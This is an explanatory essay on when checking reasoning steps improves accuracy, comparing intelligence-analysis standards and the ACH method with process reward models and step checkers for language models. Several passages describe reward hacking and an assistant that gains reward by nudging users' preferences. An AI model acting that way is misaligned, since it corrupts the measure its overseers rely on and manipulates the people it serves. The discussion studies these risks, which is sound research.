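# When does checking reasoning steps actually improve accuracy?

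## Checking the steps and checking the result

People can check a judgment by seeing whether the conclusion turns out right or by examining the reasoning behind it. Schools do both when they give marks for the answer and the working. Intelligence agencies face the same choice with their analysts. Since about 2022, researchers have also been comparing the two methods on language models. In each setting, the question is whether and when checking the steps makes the conclusions more accurate.

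Suppose an agency asks two analysts in January whether a certain government will fall to a coup before the end of the year. The first describes her sources and how far she trusts each one, works through the rival readings of the evidence, and concludes that a coup is very unlikely. The second predicts a coup on a hunch. In October the army takes the capital, so the first analyst was wrong even though she followed every rule. If the agency looks only at results, it will promote the guesser, but if it looks only at reasoning, it will keep promoting the careful analyst however often she is wrong.

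One coup cannot show which of them is the better analyst. In US intelligence reports, "very unlikely" means a probability of 5 to 20 per cent, so events described that way will sometimes happen. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that a single event can refute only a forecast of zero or 100 per cent. But if she makes several hundred forecasts and half the events she calls very unlikely occur, something is wrong with her reasoning, however good it looks.

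Language models can also reach a right answer through a wrong step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) print a model's solution to a school problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got 12, which is the right answer.

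### The terms

Outcome supervision means judging or rewarding a reasoner only by whether the final answer is right, while process supervision means doing so by the steps the reasoner takes towards the answer. Psychologists who study organisations make the same distinction between outcome and process accountability, and Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, stress that the two can mix. Some banks, for example, pay traders for profits but set limits on risk, and a trader who makes "too much money" by breaking the limits can lose the job. A mandated procedure is a set of analytic steps that an organisation requires its staff to follow or show.

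The steps to check in a language model's reasoning are in its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the computation happens inside the neural network and that the written steps need not represent it.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the task is a maths problem with a known answer, a short program can do the scoring. If no such program exists, or if developers want a finer score, they can use a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict how good an attempt is.

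An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is correct, while a process reward model scores each step. The two learn from different labels. For example, a five-step solution might have a serious mistake at step three. Under the scheme that Uesato and colleagues used, a human annotator finds the mistake, so steps one and two are labelled correct and everything from step three onwards incorrect. Outcome labels depend only on the final answer. If it is right despite the mistake, all five steps count as correct. Otherwise all five count as incorrect, even though the first two are sound.

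### Why look at the steps at all

Often nobody knows whether a conclusion was right. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, reports that 25 proved correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". The reviewers admitted that they had worded some judgments loosely enough to leave a wide margin of error. A warning of attack can also look false if an army mobilises in response and the enemy then does not attack. Still, Riehle also cites a Canadian study in which 80 per cent of one unit's forecasts were clear enough to score.

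Other results arrive too late to learn from. The AI research organisation Ought (2022), in *Supervise process, not outcomes*, gives the example of predicting a vaccine's consequences over decades. People still trust reasoning in such cases. Engineers had no record of very similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

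Results are also noisy. Tetlock and Mellers use a simple model from economics to show how this affects incentives. An analyst's output is *y = a + e*, where *a* is effort and *e* is the effect of everything outside the analyst's control. Pay is *w = s + by*, a fixed salary *s* plus a bonus at rate *b*. So *w = s + ba + be*, where the last term is pay for luck. The less predictable the world, the more a cautious analyst will prefer *b* = 0, a flat salary for following the procedure. It is less clear that the employer should prefer this, since the analyst's pay would then not depend on being right.

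Bad reasoning can reach a right answer by luck, just as good reasoning can end in a wrong one. When Uesato and colleagues rewarded a model only for its final answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in about 20 per cent of the solutions that reached the right answer. That figure is rough. It falls to 8 per cent if both raters must agree on the error and rises to 32 per cent if one rater is enough.

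Checking the steps can also show where a mistake is. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) note in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most of a model's attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labeling a whole attempt "wrong" gives little information, while labeling its steps shows where the error is.

These reasons are much weaker where results come quickly and nobody can fake them. Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest. Outcome labels also take less work to produce. In their experiment, a final answer took one to four tokens (short chunks of text) per question, while a full worked solution took hundreds. Process supervision also needs someone who understands the steps. A computer can optimise a chip layout against power consumption and area, but judging each design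 decision takes an expert.

Another advantage of outcome accountability among people is that it leaves analysts free to find methods that aren't in the guidelines. Tetlock and Mellers report that its defenders also fear process rules will turn into box-ticking, where analysts satisfy the check on a step without doing the work the step was meant to ensure.

### The safety reason

Ought adds a reason for checking steps that would hold even if it didn't make answers more accurate. Developers cannot write down a goal such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they train AI systems on a measurable sign that things went well. This measure does not fully separate things that are good from things that seem good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising the measure. If corrupting the measure is easier than doing the job, training will eventually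 favour corrupting it.

Process supervision is meant to remove that incentive. Ought gives the example of a system that advises on business decisions. Under outcome supervision, developers train it on the returns from its decisions. Under process supervision, they train it to propose actions that a human supervisor, with AI tools to help examine them, endorses in advance. The system gets no reward for a trick that raises returns for reasons nobody understands, because nobody would have endorsed it. Ought calls this "safety by construction".

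Uesato and colleagues give a narrower version of the argument. An assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction gains by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences cannot raise the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still change people's preferences, but training would not push it to. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that the argument had no experimental support at the time.

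The argument depends heavily on the supervisor. Someone who approves a step because it usually works out well is indirectly supervising outcomes, and someone who cannot follow the step is not supervising anything. Ought also concedes that training a whole system towards a single measure will almost always do better on that measure, as happened in computer vision and language processing, so competition pushes developers away from process supervision. Readers persuaded by the safety argument might accept process supervision even if it is somewhat less accurate, but those who only want right answers need evidence that supervising the steps produces them.

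### A mandate for human reasoning: Directive 203

Since 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203 has required US intelligence agencies to follow a set procedure. The directive grew out of the agencies' failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and their misjudgment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. After several inquiries, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and set out four standards for analytic work. Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, traces the list's growth to eight standards in the 2007 directive and nine in the 2015 revision.

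The revised directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards for how analysts work.

| Standard | What the analyst must do |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | Say how likely a judgment is and explain the doubts about it |
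| Distinguishing | Keep intelligence information apart from assumptions and judgments |
| Alternatives | Assess plausible rival hypotheses |
| Relevance | Address what the analysis means for its customers |
| Logic | Lead with the main message and support it with coherent argument |
| Consistency | Explain how a judgment agrees with or departs from earlier reports |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment that the information allows |
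| Visual | Use charts, maps or images where they make the message clearer |

Eight of the nine standards concern how an analyst works or writes, and the ninth is accuracy. According to Riehle, ODNI evaluators score a random sample of reports each year from 0 to 3 on every standard except accuracy, which they skip because it is so hard to determine. The annual exercise is therefore close to pure process supervision. In 2010 a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that its products were steadily improving against the standards. Riehle asks whether that made them any more successful, which the grades don't measure.

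Some critics think the directive addresses the wrong problem. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, describe the case of Curve Ball, arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The only US intelligence official who had dealt with him in person warned the CIA about his credibility. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had or had not said. The official had done what the sourcing standard now requires, but the warning made no difference.

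### Three assumptions

Marcoci and colleagues take no side on who was to blame for the two failures. They ask what must be true for the directive to improve analysis at all, and they find three assumptions that nobody had properly tested:

1. Different people can apply the standards consistently.
2. The standards capture most of what makes reasoning good.
3. Analysts who reason well reach more accurate conclusions.

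The directive needs all three. If raters disagree, a report's score depends on who happened to read it. If the standards miss what matters in reasoning, raters can agree perfectly about something trivial. If events are unpredictable enough, excellent reasoning may forecast them no better than a simple rule of thumb. Marcoci and colleagues ran two experiments on consistency and agreement with expert judgments, and left accuracy for later work. The results were fairly encouraging once raters had practised together.

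Tetlock and Mellers had already called the assumption that following procedure improves accuracy a "massive institutional bet", and they proposed a way to test it. Supervisors rate how well analysts follow the process guidelines. If the agencies also scored the analysts' forecasts for accuracy, they could see whether analysts with higher process ratings forecast better. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers may give better process ratings to analysts whose opinions they share.

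Anyone who supervises an AI's steps makes the same assumptions. Consistency means that two annotators agree on which step is wrong. Uesato and colleagues threw out about a fifth of their labelled solutions because the annotators agreed too rarely with others or had flagged the problem as ambiguous.

To capture good reasoning, the labels must cover more than whether each step is true. Lightman and colleagues found that some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that barely moved towards an answer. A checker that tests only whether each step is true would accept all of those steps.

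AI researchers can measure accuracy much more easily than intelligence agencies can, because maths problems come with answer keys. A researcher can have a reward model choose among many solutions and count how often it chooses a correct one. The results may not carry over to other tasks. Uesato and colleagues expect maths to be a favourable case because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when manipulating a user raises the satisfaction they report.

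### Three uses of a step check

A step check can be used to filter answers, instruct the reasoner or reward it. Filtering works on finished answers, as when an editor sends back a report that does not describe its sources. With a language model, the usual method is best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one the checker scores highest. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models this way and did not try to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

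Checking can be used for instruction, to teach better steps. Directive 203 requires annual training in its standards, and Bishop describes an agency whose editors developed a way to tag each correction with the standard behind it. The nearest equivalent for language models is training them to imitate human-written worked solutions. Much of the official grading of intelligence reports is also instruction. Riehle explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency reports its scores in aggregate and not to individual analysts, so a poor grade may change the next training course but does not count against the author.

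Rewarding a step attaches consequences to its score, such as a good appraisal for an analyst or reinforcement learning for a model. The reasoner is then rewarded for satisfying the checker, whether or not it did the work behind the step. This encourages box-ticking in people and reward hacking in models, where the measured reward rises while the thing it was meant to measure stays flat or falls.

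An analyst whose reports keep coming back soon learns what the editor wants, so with people, filtering gradually becomes a form of rewarding. A language model learns nothing from a discarded answer unless its developers train it on the verdict, which makes filtering and rewarding easier to separate. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) makes this distinction, separating the use of these models to select and guide answers from their use in reinforcement learning. Developers can still use one checker for both. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes a process reward model for data-analysis agents that first helped to choose among answers and then supplied rewards in training. Training with process rewards remains less common. Most popular frameworks give a single outcome reward for the whole response, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026).

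## How much sound steps tell you about the answer

Discarding answers because of their steps can only help if the steps carry information about whether the answer is right. Researchers measure this by counting how many solutions have sound steps and a right answer, sound steps and a wrong answer, unsound steps and a right answer, or unsound steps and a wrong answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts for 237 physics solutions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the same 79 questions in numbered steps. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions hard enough that leading models still fail many of them.

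The errors are the models' own, not planted. A solution counts as flawed if any step asserts something false, even if the model later corrects it, but not if it merely leaves out a justification.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Flawed steps | 24 | 83 | 107 |
| Total | 154 | 83 | 237 |

Every answer reached through sound steps was right, as were 24 of the 107 (22 per cent) reached through flawed steps. Those 24 made up 16 per cent of the 154 right answers. The two percentages are easy to confuse, but the 22 per cent applies when someone has found a flaw and is deciding whether to reject the answer, and the 16 per cent when someone knows only that the answer is right and is deciding whether to trust the reasoning.

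The box for wrong answers with no flawed step is empty partly by definition. A wrong final answer is itself a false assertion, and valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. Annotators were allowed to record a wrong answer with no locatable error, but the final labels contain no such case. In forecasting, sound reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer, as it may have for the analyst who called a coup very unlikely. Physics is therefore a favourable place to test whether steps predict answers.

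### What an imperfect checker adds

Discarding every flawed solution would leave 130 answers, all of them correct, compared with 65 per cent correct before. It would also remove 45 per cent of the answers, including 24 correct ones.

Real checkers miss some flawed reasoning and reject some sound reasoning. Sensitivity is the share of flawed reasoning that a checker flags, and specificity is the share of sound reasoning that it passes. A checker with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.67 passes, on average, 87.1 of the 130 sound solutions and 42.8 of the 107 flawed ones. If it misses flaws equally often whether the final answer is right or wrong, 9.6 of those 42.8 flawed solutions have right answers. That makes 96.7 right answers among the 129.9 passed, or 74 per cent. This checker discards 45 per cent of the answers, as many as the perfect checker, but improves accuracy only about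 a quarter as much.

For other tasks, let *q* be the share of solutions with sound steps, *t* the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *r* the share of flawed solutions that end right. As long as sound steps always lead to right answers,

accuracy of passed answers = [*qc* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)*r*] / [*qc* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)]

Yeadon and colleagues measured the sensitivity and specificity of eight language models used as checkers. In the basic condition, where the checkers saw the question and the whole solution but no reference answer, sensitivity averaged 0.619 and specificity 0.655. With those averages, the formula gives an accuracy of 75 per cent among passed answers, with 47 per cent discarded. The true accuracy is probably about 77 per cent, because the checkers caught about 65 per cent of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 52 per cent of those with right answers.

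The figures behind the average vary widely. The last three columns below come from the formula and the table of 237 solutions, again on the assumption that a checker misses flaws equally often whether the answer is right or wrong.

| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers discarded | Right answers lost | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 65% | 63% | 68% |
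| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 23% | 15% | 72% |
| Average of all eight | 0.619 | 0.655 | 47% | 39% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 94% | 93% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 45% | 27% | 85% |
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 35% | 15% | 85% |
| Perfect checker | 1 | 1 | 45% | 16% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the highest sensitivity of the eight and is nearly useless, because it flags almost everything. Its 82 per cent rests on about 13 surviving solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 end up with equally accurate answers, but Gemini discards nearly twice as many right ones on the way. (Yeadon and colleagues had inadvertently consulted Fable 5 on about three disputed labels, too few to account for its lead.)

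Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The checker with 0.60 and 0.67 removes about 50 wrong answers and 57 right ones. If a discarded answer is worth nothing, using this checker helps only when a wrong answer does more than about 1.15 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5 removes about 60 wrong answers and 22 right ones, which is worthwhile for almost anyone.

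As the model that writes the solutions improves, checking discards more right answers for each wrong one it removes, so a checker that helped with an earlier model may do net harm with a better one. Suppose 90 per cent of solutions are sound and 22 per cent of flawed ones still reach the right answer, so that 92 per cent of answers are right before any check. A checker that catches 60 per cent of flawed solutions and passes 67 per cent of sound ones raises accuracy to 95 per cent among the answers it keeps, but it discards more than a third of all answers and loses nearly seven right ones for every wrong one it removes.

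A checker that rarely flags a sound step can still flag many sound solutions, giving it a low specificity. If it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it flags a sound solution of *n* steps with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 2 per cent and 20 steps, that probability is 33 per cent, so the checker's specificity on whole solutions is only 0.67. To flag only 5 per cent of sound 20-step solutions, it would have to wrongly flag about one sound step in 400.

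Assuming independence is a simplification, since a checker that objects to a certain notation will do so every time it appears. Yeadon and colleagues also tested step-by-step checking directly. They showed each checker one step at a time, hid the later steps, and counted a solution as flagged if the checker objected to any step. Specificity ranged from 0.178 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.967 for Fable 5, so a strong checker can avoid flagging many correct solutions. On average, though, the checkers did slightly worse step by step than when they read the whole solution. They missed 42 per cent of flawed solutions, compared with 38 per cent, and correctly named the first false step in 20 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent. A monitor that has to stop an AI system before it acts must also check step by step, because it cannot wait for the conclusion.

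### How firm the 24 are

All the figures so far depend on the labels being correct. Physicists and a debate between two language models labelled the solutions independently. The physicists covered 174 of the 237 solutions, and the debate covered all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. On the solutions that both had labelled, they agreed on whether the final answer was right in 96 per cent of cases and on whether the solution contained an error in 79 per cent. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51 per cent of the time, while chance alone would give 15 per cent. In an earlier pilot, six annotators marked 18 solutions, and pairs of them chose the same step 43 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent if neighbouring steps counted as a match.

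The 79 per cent matters most for a filter, which only needs to detect whether a flaw exists. The right-but-flawed count is the least certain of the four, because the lead author had to settle 16 of its 24 labels. The labellers also had access to the reference answers, and knowing that an answer was right may have made them less suspicious of the working, so the true count could be higher.

On the other hand, hardly any of the 24 errors undermined the argument. Yeadon and colleagues sorted them by the part they played in the solution:

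- Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired.
- Seven concerned side remarks that the answer did not need.
- Seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that left the requested result unchanged. In one of these, the same spurious factor entered two parts of a calculation and cancelled out.
- Two left the right answer without a valid argument.

One of the last two came from a question about which property of a violin changes when the player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether it goes up or down. The model said "down" because the amplitude falls, but the question was about the resonance frequency, which also falls.

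If "flawed" meant only that the argument for the answer fails, the 22 solutions with harmless errors would move to the table's sound row, and flawed reasoning would lead to a right answer in 2 of 85 cases, about 2 per cent instead of 22 per cent. A checker that uses the strict definition rejects those 22 right answers, even though their arguments mostly hold. One that looks for fatal errors keeps them, but it has to judge which errors are fatal. Yeadon and colleagues didn't ask annotators to make that judgment because they expected it to be less reliable than finding the first false step.

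### What happens when the checker knows the answer

People who test checkers usually have an answer key and can show it to the checker. Yeadon and colleagues ran the eight models again with the reference answer in the prompt. They told the models that this answer was known to be correct and warned them that a right answer can come from faulty steps. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 0.637 to 0.796.

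Nearly all of the improvement in detection came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that the checkers flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer but a flaw, the share flagged fell by 8 points, which is within the margin of error. A short program that ignores the steps and flags every answer that differs from the key would score 0.888 on balanced accuracy, higher than the average checker, but it would miss all 24 of those flawed solutions.

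The checkers may have been matching answers more than evaluating the reasoning. To test this, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the checkers the same solutions but changed which answer the prompt certified as correct. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the prompt now presented the solution's own answer as the correct one. The share of these solutions that the checkers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no answer. In 177 cases, a checker had earlier identified the first false step correctly without help. The checkers passed the solution in 55 per cent of those cases when the prompt confirmed the wrong answer, compared with 1 per cent when it gave the true answer.

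The reverse swap, tested on 50 sound solutions, also had an effect. Here the prompt labelled as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases, the checker marked a step in the middle of the derivation as wrong, although the reviewers had found no error there.

Being better at checking did not protect a model from deferring to the prompt. Fable 5 flagged 83 per cent of the wrong-answer solutions unaided, but 19 per cent when the prompt endorsed their conclusions. Some of this deference is reasonable, because a reliable answer key is evidence about whether a solution contains an error. But of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically defective. A model that reproduces one of these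 answers gets false confirmation, even if nobody meant to mislead it.

Anyone buying or building a step checker should therefore ask for its scores without the answer key. With a key, a simple comparison already catches wrong answers, so a step checker is needed only to find right answers with bad reasoning, and the key did not help these models find those. If the checker must have the key, it helps to make it give a verdict first. Checkers that did so named the exact first false step in 42 per cent of flawed solutions, compared with 38 per cent when they had the key from the start and 26 per cent when they never had it.

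Reference material seems to help much less when there is no short answer to compare. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected more than 5,000 language-model proofs for competition problems and had former olympiad contestants mark each one correct or incorrect. Giving AI judges a full reference solution alongside the proof barely changed their accuracy. GPT-5 went from 89.3 to 89.0 per cent and o3 from 83.1 to 85.9.

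### Why the table changes with the task

The 22 per cent figure comes from hard physics questions with open answers. Yeadon and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses rarer. In other tasks, right answers with flawed reasoning can be much more common or almost absent, partly because the number of possible answers differs. Someone whose reasoning has failed will seldom reach the right number out of thousands, but will be right half the time when choosing between two options.

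Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared the two extremes, using 500 competition-style maths problems and a preference judgment task, in which a model reads two responses to the same request, writes a critique and says which response is better. In maths, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested. In preference judgment, when Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict, its critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time. The figure was 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a smaller model trained specially for judging.

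These figures, like the 16 per cent for physics, are shares of right answers. To work out how often flawed reasoning leads to a right answer, we also need the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge picks the better response 75 times in 100, and its critique is flawed in 26 per cent of those cases. That gives about 20 right verdicts with flawed critiques. Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques too, which adds about 25 more. About 20 of the 45 flawed critiques, or roughly 44 per cent, would then come with a right verdict.

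The researchers checked each critique for flaws by comparing it with one a human had written about the same pair, so a judge could be marked down for giving a good reason the human hadn't thought of. On 49 critiques they labelled by hand, versions of this comparison using Gemini 2.5 Pro were right 80 to 94 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to support a large gap between the two tasks, but not the exact percentages.

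Yes-or-no questions, including whether a proof is correct, have the same weakness. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-4o scored 0.23 on a full proof-checking task. When it only had to say whether each proof was correct, it scored 0.51, about the same as random guessing.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, wrote down a formula for the effect. For a question with *n* options,

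P(right | flawed) = (1 − *λ*)*s* + *λ*/*n*

Here *λ* is the weight of pure guessing, and *s* is how strongly the model leans towards the right option despite its bad reasoning. If every flawed attempt ends in a guess (*λ* = 1), the chance of a right answer is 50 per cent with two options, 25 with four and 10 with ten. But *s* can matter more than the number of options, *n*. It is high when the wrong options are weak enough for a confused reader to rule them out. With *λ* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.6, going from four options to ten only lowers the chance from 42.5 to 35 per cent. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones more tempting, so that *s* falls to 0.1, lowers it to 17.5 per cent.

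Their experiments support this indirectly. They cut ten-option exam questions down to two options, trained small models on them with rewards only for right answers, and tested the models on ten-option questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2 per cent when the remaining wrong option was the most tempting one and 49.4 per cent when it was the least tempting. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0 and 39.9 per cent. The developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 had either dropped multiple-choice questions from training or rewritten them as open-ended ones.

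Open answers don't remove the problem if a common mistake gives the right number. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied 20,964 answers that school pupils gave, with explanations, to maths questions on a teaching platform. Expert raters judged 60 per cent of them right with sound reasoning, 38 per cent wrong, and only 2 per cent right with flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning therefore led to a right answer about 4 per cent of the time, but 71 per cent of those right answers came from two of the 15 questions. One was (−8) − (−5). A pupil who thinks "8 minus 5 is 3, and there are negatives, so −3" gets it right, but would get (−5) − (−8) wrong by the same rule. An equation such as 2*y* = 24 has no such shortcut, and pupils almost never got it right with flawed reasoning.

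The easiest remedy here is for whoever writes the question to work out what answers the usual mistakes would give, and change the numbers if one of those answers is right. Checking the explanations is much harder, because right answers with flawed explanations are so rare. The best model that Imran and Bulathwela tested, Gemini 3 Flash, caught 84 per cent of these and passed 94 per cent of the right answers with sound explanations. They estimate that it would still raise about four false alarms for every real detection.

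The highest figure comes from GRACE, a test set built by Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*. The models in this study had to answer questions from a supplied text, and human annotators marked every step in 437 of their reasoning traces. Of the traces with at least one "unfaithful" step, 49.5 per cent still reached the right answer. "Unfaithful" here means that the supplied text does not support the step. (Elsewhere in research on AI reasoning, faithfulness usually means that the written steps reflect what actually produced the answer.)

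| Task | Flawed reasoning that ended right | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' maths (Imran and Bulathwela) | 4% | 3% |
| Hard physics (Yeadon and colleagues) | 22% | 16% |
| Questions on a supplied text (Pham and colleagues) | 49.5% | not reported |
| Choosing the better of two responses (Wang and colleagues) | not reported | 26–44% |

Multiple choice doesn't explain GRACE's high figure, which was 47.3 per cent for the exam questions with options and 51.6 per cent for the questions that needed facts from several passages and a free-text answer. The definition of a flaw explains more. In one trace, a model had to find the main airport of a football club's home city. It correctly stated that the club's district, Bromma, is in Stockholm, but the text didn't mention this, so the step counted as unfaithful even though the answer was right. In another trace, the model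 misread a legal argument and corrected itself in the next step. Pham and colleagues also chose traces on which AI judges had disagreed, so their sample has more borderline steps than ordinary output would.

A model can also get the right answer without sound reasoning if it already knows the answer, however many answers are possible. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a small model that its developers had rewarded only for right answers. Some of its problems came from a US competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The model still reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Some were coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, which Mang and colleagues call "miracle steps", the derivation failed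 but the correct result appeared anyway.

Mang and colleagues then made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83 per cent of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent of problems with other kinds of unsound solution. They think that the model had probably memorised many answers from its training data. Stronger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions chosen because the small model had only ever got them right through unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25.

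The table also depends on the model. Dekoninck and colleagues took three models with similar final-answer scores and measured how much each score fell when an answer counted only if it came with a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8 per cent and o3's by almost 30. A right answer from o3 was therefore much weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a right answer from Gemini, and a user could not have learned this from their final-answer scores.

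Anyone planning to filter answers by their steps therefore has to fill in the table for their own task and model, which takes more labelling than one might expect. Even with 107 flawed solutions, the 22 per cent for physics has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The true margin is somewhat wider because each question had three solutions, one from each model.

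## Choosing steps that are worth requiring

The physics reviewers checked whether each step was true, but an organisation that requires a method usually checks only whether its staff followed it. Accuracy may not improve even if everyone complies, either because the method gives bad answers when people apply it correctly or because it tells them to do what they would have done anyway.

Both problems appear in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), one of the best-known ways for intelligence analysts to meet Directive 203's standard on rival hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to rely on evidence that supports a favoured hypothesis and neglect the rest. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". A 2009 US government handbook also described it as highly effective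 but cited no evidence for this, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*.

### How the method works

The version that Mandel and colleagues tested has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses. They should exclude one another and together cover every possibility.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. In each cell, rate how consistent the item is with the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
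4. Remove items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the smallest total of inconsistencies is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future developments to watch for.

Most of this is ordinary good practice, but the fifth step is peculiar because it ignores positive ratings. Suppose one hypothesis has four ratings of 2 and one of −2, while another has three zeros, a 1 and a −1. The second ranks higher, even though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly fit the first.

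Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white". Intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon", and a single contrary fact seldom refutes those.

### A correct matrix with the wrong answer

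Suppose an army is massing near a border. An analyst has two hypotheses, an exercise (H1) and an invasion (H2), and knows that nine in ten such build-ups have been exercises. She then learns that the army has cancelled all leave, which happens before 30 per cent of exercises and 60 per cent of invasions. She also learns that it has moved field hospitals forward, which happens before 40 per cent of exercises and 70 per cent of invasions.

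| | H1: exercise | H2: invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the evidence (the prior) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of cancelled leave | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability of field hospitals | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistent items | 2 | 0 |
| Product of the three probabilities | 0.108 | 0.042 |
| Probability after the evidence | 72% | 28% |

Suppose she counts an item as inconsistent with a hypothesis if it would happen less than half the time when that hypothesis is true. She then finds two items inconsistent with an exercise and none inconsistent with an invasion. Using ACH, she would therefore expect an invasion.

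Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then divides by the total. If the two items are independent under each hypothesis, the probability of an exercise is 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.042), or 72 per cent. An analyst who followed the matrix in many such cases would be wrong in about 72 per cent of them.

The evidence points towards invasion, since it is 3.5 times as likely before an invasion as before an exercise. But exercises started out nine times as likely, so an exercise is still more likely. With these two items, the count gives the likelier hypothesis only if the prior for an exercise is below about 78 per cent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) note more generally in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that ACH can depart from Bayes' rule when the hypotheses start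 out far from equally likely.

A matrix can hold a valid calculation if its scores are different from the ones ACH uses. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. In base 2, the prior odds of nine to one give an exercise a score of 3.17. Cancelled leave is half as likely under an exercise as under an invasion, which subtracts 1, and the field hospitals subtract another 0.81. The total is 1.36, which means odds of about 2.6 to one, or 72 per cent again. ACH leaves out the prior and uses crude scores for the evidence.

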